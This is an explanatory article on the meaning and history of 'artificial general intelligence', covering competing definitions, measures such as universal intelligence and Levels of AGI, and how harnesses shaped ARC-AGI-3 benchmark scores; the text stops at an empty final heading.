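# Artificial general intelligence: what the term means and why its misuse is treated as a separate concern

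## What the term means and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, learning and using language. Researchers have used the term since the late 1990s, and several of the largest AI companies now name AGI as their goal. Researchers have never agreed on a test for it, so two well-informed people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. This disagreement matters in practice because companies and governments make plans that depend on AGI arriving, and because a system that can help with almost any task can also help someone who intends harm.

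### Models and benchmarks

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and little on rules written by a programmer. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides how to release it. In training, the developer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT first learns to predict the next fragment of a text, and is then trained further to answer questions and carry out instructions. Abilities such as translating French or finding a mistake in a spreadsheet emerge from training without anyone writing rules for them, so the developer has to test the finished model to find out which ones it has.

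Much of that testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems with each other or with people. A school mathematics benchmark might hold 500 problems with known answers and score a system by the share it gets right. The score can mislead if the problems were among the training examples, because the model may be repeating answers from its training. For this reason, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, calls for tests that stay private. The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that feeds it tasks, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The paper compares crediting the model with what the harness adds to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. It still recommends testing the whole system, because developers often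 don't disclose the inner workings and testing the model alone would not show how the product performs in use.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a narrow system. It could not have played draughts without new programming. A present-day language model is a general-purpose model, meaning that people can use the same trained model for many different tasks, such as explaining one of Deep Blue's games, writing a simple chess program and helping with a tax return. Whether it also counts as AGI depends on how wide a range of tasks it must handle under the definition used, and how well it must do them.

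### From the founders' aim to single tasks

The researchers who founded the field of AI wanted to build general intelligence, but they didn't need the word "general" because there was no other kind of AI to distinguish it from. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the following summer. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems that only humans could then solve. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. They acknowledged that the computers of the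 day might be too slow and have too little memory, but thought the main obstacle was their own inability to write programs that made full use of them.

The General Problem Solver, an early attempt at general intelligence, split a goal into smaller and smaller goals until a simple rule of thumb could deal with each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of discs and pegs, and sums in which letters stand for digits. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book that gave the field its name, argue that these were not general problems, because the program learned nothing from solving them. Herbert Simon, one of the program's designers, predicted in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years.

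Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, describes a major shift of emphasis in the field from general-purpose programs to what he calls "performance programs", whose competence is highly specialised. These were attractive because funding agencies had grown impatient by the 1970s and wanted applications, and a researcher can finish, check and sell a program that diagnoses one group of diseases. Projects that kept the larger aim tended to drift from it. Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the mid-1980s, was an attempt to write down all of common sense in formal logic, by hand. Goertzel and Pennachin judge that it produced a useful database and a specialised inference engine, but no research programme for building an autonomous intelligence.

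They report that by the early 2000s, work on general intelligence had a reputation close to that of work on perpetual motion. They thought the comparison unfair, because well-established physical laws count against perpetual motion and no known law counts against AGI. They also doubted the assumption that had made the turn to narrow work respectable, that solutions to separate subproblems would eventually add up to the whole. They argued that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. Nilsson was more hopeful about the specialised programs. He expected the field to return to its general aim, with broad, humanlike programs using the narrow ones as tools, as people do. Language models that call on a calculator or a search engine bear some resemblance to that forecast.

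### Gubrud, Legg and Goertzel

The earliest known use of the phrase is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. It warns that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could destroy the military balance between states. In molecular manufacturing, machines assemble products, including copies of themselves, at the scale of molecules. If production can double repeatedly within hours, a state that starts its build-up slightly late falls hopelessly behind, so every state has a reason to start early and strike first. Gubrud also argued that people, more than materials or technology, limit how much a country can manufacture and how hard it can fight, because they tire, need rest, make mistakes and resist orders that seem senseless to them. With AI as a general replacement for the human brain, a state could have an arms industry and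 a military that act on command without delay or refusal.

Gubrud's definition follows from that worry. He uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, which can acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and take over from human minds at almost any stage of "industrial or military operations". They need not resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace a person in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", so it reads like a remark about cognition in general, whereas the original is about replacing people in industry and the military.

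Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and the term later came into use separately. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, Goertzel recalled that he dropped that title as too provocative, because narrow AI is real AI too. He wrote to friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned only later that Gubrud had used the phrase first.

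Accounts of the term's origin differ slightly. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg himself, date his suggestion of the term to 2001, whereas Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, puts it at "2002 or so". Peter Voss, who contributed a chapter to Goertzel and Pennachin's book, writes in *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019) that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together. Goertzel could have claimed a share of the credit but gives it all to Legg, which makes the usual attribution to Legg the safer one. The book took years to appear, and Springer lists the hardcover under 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007.

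In the preface, the editors, Goertzel and Pennachin, concede that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term". They loosely define AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. The opening chapter goes further, describing a program "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

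Gubrud's definition does not require worries or feelings. It depends on where a system can stand in for a person, while Goertzel and Pennachin's depends on what the system is like internally and how it copes with novelty. The two definitions can therefore give opposite verdicts. Software that ran factories, flew aircraft and planned military campaigns as well as any human staff, learning whatever each job required, would meet Gubrud's definition. It would fail Goertzel and Pennachin's if it had no understanding of itself and no control over its own aims. They could well have accepted a program with the mind of a bright ten-year-old, curious, self-aware and quick to learn unfamiliar games and puzzles, but it would fail Gubrud's definition because it could not replace a human in planning a battle.

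Goertzel and Pennachin also disagreed with Gubrud about using humans as the standard. Some academics then preferred the term "human-level intelligence", but Goertzel and Pennachin objected that people perform at very different levels on different tasks, so it is hard to say what the human level would be for a machine built differently. Goertzel also had reservations about his own term. He liked its echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But no real intelligence is completely general, as Goertzel admits, since every system handles some kinds of problem better than others. The meaning of "intelligence" is also unsettled, and Legg and a co-author collected more than 70 definitions of it. In 2012, Goertzel and Pei Wang left self-understanding out of the short description. Their *Introduction* describes intelligence as a general-purpose capability that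 includes the ability to "broadly generalize to fundamentally new areas".

In these early texts, AGI is the name of a line of research as much as of a machine. That changed when companies took up the term. Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, to build general intelligence, and Google bought the firm in 2014. OpenAI started in 2015, and its 2018 charter gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Vagueness is more of a problem in a company's goal than in the name of a research field, because people will ask whether the company has reached the goal, and the loose definitions of 1997 and 2007 offer no way to tell. In March 2026, a quarter of a century after he suggested the term, Legg was one of the colleagues who wrote with Burnell that no clear framework exists for measuring progress towards AGI, and that people often use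 the word as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable system.

### Strong AI and superintelligence

Some of the confusion comes from two older, related terms. One is "strong AI", which the philosopher John Searle introduced in 1980 as a name for the claim that a computer running the right program really understands, rather than merely simulating understanding. He named the claim in order to attack it, using a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. The man's replies may satisfy Chinese speakers outside, but he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer following a program is in the same position. Whether or not the argument succeeds, it leaves open what such a system can do. Gubrud's machines could run every factory in the world without being conscious, while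 an artificial mouse might have experiences but be able to do only what a mouse does.

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean roughly what people now call AGI, and many writers followed him. Goertzel avoided the phrase partly because Searle had already used it to mean something else, and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair label for programs as good at their one task as Deep Blue.

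Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, whereas most definitions of AGI require only that a system match people. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, defines "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as an intellect far above the human one and gives "strong AI" as another synonym. A reader who uses the terms this way will take an announcement that AGI has arrived to mean that a machine can outthink everyone, when the person who made it may have meant that a machine can match an ordinary office worker.

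The gap between human-level and superhuman AI may turn out to be short. Gubrud observed that a machine with human intelligence would work without rest, have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. He concluded that a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability. He also thought it likely that real systems would develop in uneven and unexpected ways and bypass human equivalence altogether. However, a short gap between the two would not be a reason to use the same term for both.

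Definitions of AGI use one of three criteria: a system's ability to learn, how its abilities compare with people's, or how much economically valuable work it can do. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. It includes fraud, such as having a model write letters in a bank's name, but not mistakes, such as a doctor trusting a model's wrong dosage.

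## Narrow systems, general systems and the ability to learn new tasks

A narrow system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, and its limits show most clearly when the task changes. Deep Blue took in the position of the pieces on a chessboard and produced a move. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had done a good deal of work on it. (Legg's co-author, Marcus Hutter, works on the mathematical theory of intelligence.)

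AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned to do this from proteins whose shapes biologists had already measured. It is still a narrow system, because all its learning took place in training, under the direction of its developers. A biologist who wants to know whether a mutation is likely to cause disease can't teach AlphaFold this new task by explaining it. DeepMind's researchers had to adapt AlphaFold and train it further to produce AlphaMissense, a model for that purpose.

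A language model takes in text, and often images, so people can ask it for anything they can put into words. If a user tells it that knights now move three squares forward instead of two, it can attempt a game under the new rule without a programmer's help. It may play badly or even make illegal moves. Generality means that the user can change the task, even if the system does the new one badly.

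### Breadth, performance and learning

Breadth is the number and variety of tasks that a system can do, performance is how well it does them, and learning is how fast it masters a new one. A system can be strong in one of these and weak in another. Suppose programmers wrote a million separate programs, each as good at its task as Deep Blue was at chess, and put them all behind one menu. The result would have great breadth and excellent performance, but it could not learn a task that was missing from the menu. A ten-year-old child does few jobs well but can pick up an unfamiliar card game in minutes.

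Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and treat this as a question of time. An agent that has to deal with a difficult problem immediately needs experience. An agent with unlimited time may need very little intelligence, because it could eventually find a solution by trying a vast number of possibilities. They conclude that intelligence lies between these two cases, in learning and adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

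Outside observers cannot easily tell how much of a language model's competence comes from learning in this sense and how much comes from similar questions in its training text. The difference doesn't matter to a client who only wants the answer to a legal question, but it matters to someone trying to predict how the model will handle a problem that nobody foresaw.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to people, animals and machines. They condensed ten definitions by psychologists into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will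 come up, earning a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, a more capable agent will notice this after some rounds and change its guess.

Their formula adds up an agent's results over every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as a coin game or chess.
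- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out a total reward of more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine".
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

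The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every additional bit of complexity, so simple environments count for more. Legg and Hutter need a weighting because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. They justify this one by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, test-setters count only 10 as the intelligent continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

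In a toy example with two environments, the simple one has K = 2 and therefore a weight of 1/4, while the complex one has K = 5 and a weight of 1/32.

| Agent | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.169 |
| Specialist in the complex environment | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Specialist in the simple environment | 1 | 0 | 0.250 |

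The generalist easily beats the specialist in the complex environment. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure of intelligence to produce the same result for Deep Blue, the chess computer. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so the measure gives it little weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments. They calculate that even a crude learner would score higher, such as one that records which actions have led to reward, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

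However, the specialist in the simple environment outscores the generalist, even though it earns nothing in the other one. To overtake it, the generalist would have to earn more than 8/9 of the available reward in both. Adding more environments helps the generalist, since the specialist earns nothing in them, but the gain is limited because the weights of all environments together cannot exceed 1. An environment with K = 2 always has at least a quarter of the total weight. Skill in a few very simple environments can therefore outweigh competence in many complicated ones.

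The ranking also depends on how complexity is measured. The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, and a language with a ready-made command for the complex environment could give that environment K = 2 and the other K = 5. The two specialists would then swap scores, while the generalist would stay at 0.169. Legg and Hutter reply that one reference machine can always imitate another using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most that length, which is small for any reasonable machine. But K is an exponent in their formula, so even a small change in K can matter. A difference of three bits can change a weight eightfold, enough to reverse the ranking in the toy case, and a difference of ten bits can change it by a factor of about a thousand.

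Nobody can calculate K in general, either. A programmer can show that K is at most 50 by writing a program of 50 bits. Showing that K is exactly 50 would require ruling out every shorter program, but some of those keep running, and no general method can tell which will ever finish. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this is the main drawback of their measure, but they distinguish a definition from a test. They note that no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random, but that defining "random" as "passes these checks" would be worse, because someone could then construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Any definition of AGI that consists of a list of benchmarks has the same problem.

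*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection, rejecting Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor as the basis for a definition of intelligence. In the toy case, the preference for simplicity decides which agent scores higher. A person who cares mainly about complicated environments, such as hospitals or law courts, has no obvious reason to accept weights that favor simple ones.

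### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

Universal intelligence scores an agent by the reward it collects, whatever the source of its skill. An agent that learns an environment quickly can get the same score as one whose designer built in the right answers. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition that separates the two in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has already met.

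If two programs become equally good at chess, one after 200 games and the other after 20 million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, unless its designers gave it a library of openings. In that case, part of its skill came from prior knowledge. Deep Blue would rate very low because nearly all of its skill came from the people who built it.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of benchmarks based on this idea. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can, just as efficiently. The first two benchmarks in the series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles with coloured grids. A few pairs of grids show the effect of an unstated rule, and the system has to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising answers should not help.

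Developers can get round this by having a model generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, checking the solutions automatically and training the model on the results until little in the test is new to it. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. While working on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own number code for colours, which its instructions had not mentioned. Narrow systems can also score well on this kind of test, even though it is meant to measure general learning. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small model, trained only on data from the benchmark for a little over four hours on a single chip, that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

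ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small computer games that have no instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and the difference between inside and outside. The format is close to what Legg and Hutter call a dynamic test, in which the subject gets feedback after each attempt and has to adapt. They thought such tests were promising but expensive to run with a human tester, and suggested automating the tester's role.

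The foundation scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful human took by the number the system took, and squaring the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that plays the first three levels as efficiently as a human and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A system that completed only the first level of every such game, with nearly four times the human number of actions, would score about 0.5%.

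The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people can solve each game at the first attempt, not that an average person can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Using the foundation's logs, OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score because it was explaining its own model's low score, but the estimate is plausible given how the foundation selected the games.

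### From 0.50% to 99.9%

At the launch in March 2026, the best general-purpose model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% according to revised figures the foundation published in April. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it on the same set of private games, 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

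The harnesses differ in what the model retains from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to work from whatever visible notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off. OpenAI had already tried these settings on GPT-5.6 Sol, after noticing that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

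Memory therefore accounts for most of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Keeping earlier work seems to matter more than thinking longer before each move.

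To compare Astra with other companies' models, 62.7% is the right figure, because the others played under similar restrictions. Many reports, including TNW's, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two conditions. With the Standard harness for both, Astra's score is still eight times as high. For a comparison with people, 99.9% is the better figure, because the human players could remember what they had just been thinking and did not have to play from written notes alone. ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness too, which is a reasonable requirement for a machine but stricter than what its human testers faced.

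Other harnesses provide far more help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write the rules of each game as a computer program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. They report about 99% on the public games without changing the models, although they replayed low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its harness, against the model's official 30.16%. ARC Prize has not verified the scores of Zeng and colleagues, and Strands Agents is not a neutral judge of the product it is promoting.

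Chollet's definition gives a reason to treat such results differently from Astra's. When people design a strategy for the games and build it into the harness, part of the skill is theirs. That kind of help can transfer poorly. When the foundation tried a harness from Duke University with Claude Opus 4.6, the model's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The Provider Adapter improves the model's memory without giving advice about how to play, and OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products.

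Astra learned the games more efficiently than people did, by the foundation's measure. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient learners than machines, and acknowledges that they did not.

The count of actions measures only part of what Chollet's definition covers, though. It includes the experience a system gains during a game but not its training, and an outside tester can't see how many similar games the training included. It also leaves out cost. The run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or around $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most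 work. ARC Prize cites these limits of the format and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

No higher verified score has come to light since, but some competitors had no score at all, which weakens the evidence of a lead. The software developer Simon Willison noted in September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result on the benchmark.

### Whether anything is truly general

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, 2026) argues that the search for general intelligence rests on a mistake, because nothing is truly general, not even people. According to the paper, evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking and recognising objects, and we mistake this for generality because we cannot see our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded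 as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat him.

They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It shows that every method of learning or search does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each equally likely, so no method is best for every problem. Suppose that it has been sunny for three days and a forecaster has to predict whether the fourth will bring sun or rain. Two four-day sequences begin with three days of sun, one ending in sun and the other in rain. If both are equally likely, a forecaster who expects the pattern to continue does no better than one who expects it to break, and the first three days don't help predict the fourth.

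Goldfeder and colleagues add an argument from limited resources. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better at those. They conclude that nobody could build a system that meets a definition of AGI covering every possible task, and that definitions covering only what humans do are not really about generality. They propose replacing the term with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans cannot.

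The theorem is sound, but its premise describes the world poorly. The premise is that orderly sequences are no more likely than disorderly ones, and almost all possible sequences are disorderly. In reality, the sun rises every day and objects stay where people put them, so a learner that expects regularities does better than one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter explicitly drop the premise by giving simple environments more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues object that no system with finite resources could perform strongly across all the environments in Legg and Hutter's definition. They are right that such a system could not get a perfect score, but universal intelligence is a scale, and one system can score higher than another without either being near the top.

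The argument from limited resources also depends on the tasks having little in common. A child who learns to read gets access to history, cookery and law at once, without having to divide a fixed amount of effort between them. How much AI systems gain in this way has to be tested. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, and outperformed most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots. If that holds up outside a simulation, specialised systems aren't always better. But far more computing power has been used on a large general model than on a typical specialised one, and Cognizant's small puzzle-solver shows that a specialised system can do a lot with very little.

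Goldfeder and colleagues report a different reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who say that the critics confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and that a brain can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems within a lifetime. This answer is stronger, because an ability that would take a million years to exercise is little help in deciding what a person or a machine can do now.

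A more modest reply is that "general" need only cover the tasks people care about, just as a hospital can be called general though it treats only people. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are quarrelling over a word, and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. They fear that taking people as the model of generality will lead researchers to imitate human abilities and neglect useful ones that humans lack. That is a good argument against making human abilities the upper limit of research, but it does not show that a definition with a limited range is inconsistent. Their own proposal also has a limited range, since somebody has to decide which tasks are "important".

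Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim of generality has no definite meaning until the speaker states the set of tasks, how often each kind comes up, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. An unrestricted set includes problems that no computer can solve, while the meaning of a claim about a restricted set depends mostly on which tasks are chosen. Small changes to the mix of tasks can also change whether a system qualifies. If AGI requires success at 90% of office tasks and a system succeeds at exactly 90%, adding a few more of the tasks it fails at would disqualify it, even though the system itself had not changed. Like Goertzel and Pennachin, Majumdar rejects "human-level intelligence" as a standard, in his case because people differ so much from one another.

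## Definitions that compare a system with human abilities

To compare an AI system with people, researchers have to choose which people to use as the standard, which tasks to set and how to combine the results. Each choice can change the conclusion. For example, a language model with weak Swedish would outscore almost all British adults on a Swedish test, but hardly any Swedish speakers.

### Levels of AGI

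Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replace the question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. The rows show performance, and the columns show whether a system is narrow or general. They had in mind the levels of driving automation, which had made progress and policy on self-driving cars easier to discuss. A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of adults who have the skill in question. For example, a system's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

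| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
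| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its level is the one it reaches on most of those tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics, so they classed it as Emerging AGI. They think Competent AGI is the level closest to what many earlier definitions meant by AGI.

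The 99th-percentile level was originally named "Virtuoso AGI" and later renamed "Exceptional AGI", the name used in a 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and others. Google DeepMind's safety work has adopted this level, so its plans for AGI concern a system much more capable than what many other people mean by the term.

The grid rates systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it, so AGI needs neither consciousness nor any resemblance to a brain. The rating also covers abilities that aren't put to use. A system that could do a notary's work would qualify even if the law reserved that work for people. But Morris and colleagues also want tests to resemble real use, which can conflict with rating potential. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people struggle to write the prompts that produce its best images.

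They gave DALL-E 2 the higher rating because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. By their own rule, though, the comparison group should be adults who are skilled at drawing, and beating most of the public is no evidence that it reaches the 90th percentile of illustrators. They do call their ratings approximate, and argue that reliable ratings would require a standard set of tasks.

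Morris and colleagues don't propose such a set or say how many tasks make up "most". Suppose a system takes ten tests and reaches the 95th percentile on six, the 60th on one and the 20th on three. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means at least 70%, the system is only Competent, and if it means at least 90%, it is Emerging. They expect the right share to be very high but below 100%, since people also fail at some tasks. They want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to, because nobody can list everything a general system should be able to do.

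*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses frameworks for settling claims about AGI, credits the grid with making generality explicit but finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of tests. Someone has to control those revisions, and Google DeepMind, which wrote the framework, could end up with a large say in whether its own systems have reached a given level.

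The grid also has only two columns. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and propose five degrees of generality based on how broad a range of tasks a system has mastered. A model that can do any office task involving text, but nothing with pictures or sound, fits neither column well. A finer scale would describe it better but would still need an agreed list of tasks.

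Autonomy has its own six-level scale. At level 0, a person works without AI. At level 1, AI is a tool for small parts of a task, like a grammar checker. At level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, and at level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4, it leads the work with human guidance, and at level 5 it acts on its own. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it, so a company could build an Exceptional AGI and only let it answer questions. Morris and colleagues expect most of the danger from systems below the Expert level to come from what people do with them, including misuse.

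### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the list of tasks that the grid lacks. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors include the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about language models. They define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each.

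The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Researchers developed it by giving people many tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as recognising a rule from examples. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning or working memory, and the top layer is general intelligence. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow this theory to some extent.

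Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and describe tasks for the narrow abilities within each one. The domains exclude physical skills. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100%, which they equate with AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half the points for culture |
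| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half the points for finding rules from examples, all for adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All the points for sounds, most for images |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | All the points for not making things up |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | All the points for visual reasoning, half for perception |
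| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | All the points for speech sounds, rhythm and music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

An earlier version of the scores gave GPT-5 58%.

The domain where both models scored zero covers tasks such as naming someone the model met yesterday or continuing to use a format the user asked for earlier in the week. The models kept what they had learned in training but could not add to it from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and consider it perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI.

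GPT-5 has a jagged profile, meaning that it is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. It got full marks for calculus and none for recalling yesterday's shopping list. Jagged profiles also matter for safety. Morris and colleagues warn that a system could be dangerous if it became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning, and Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI.

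### Weights and human tests

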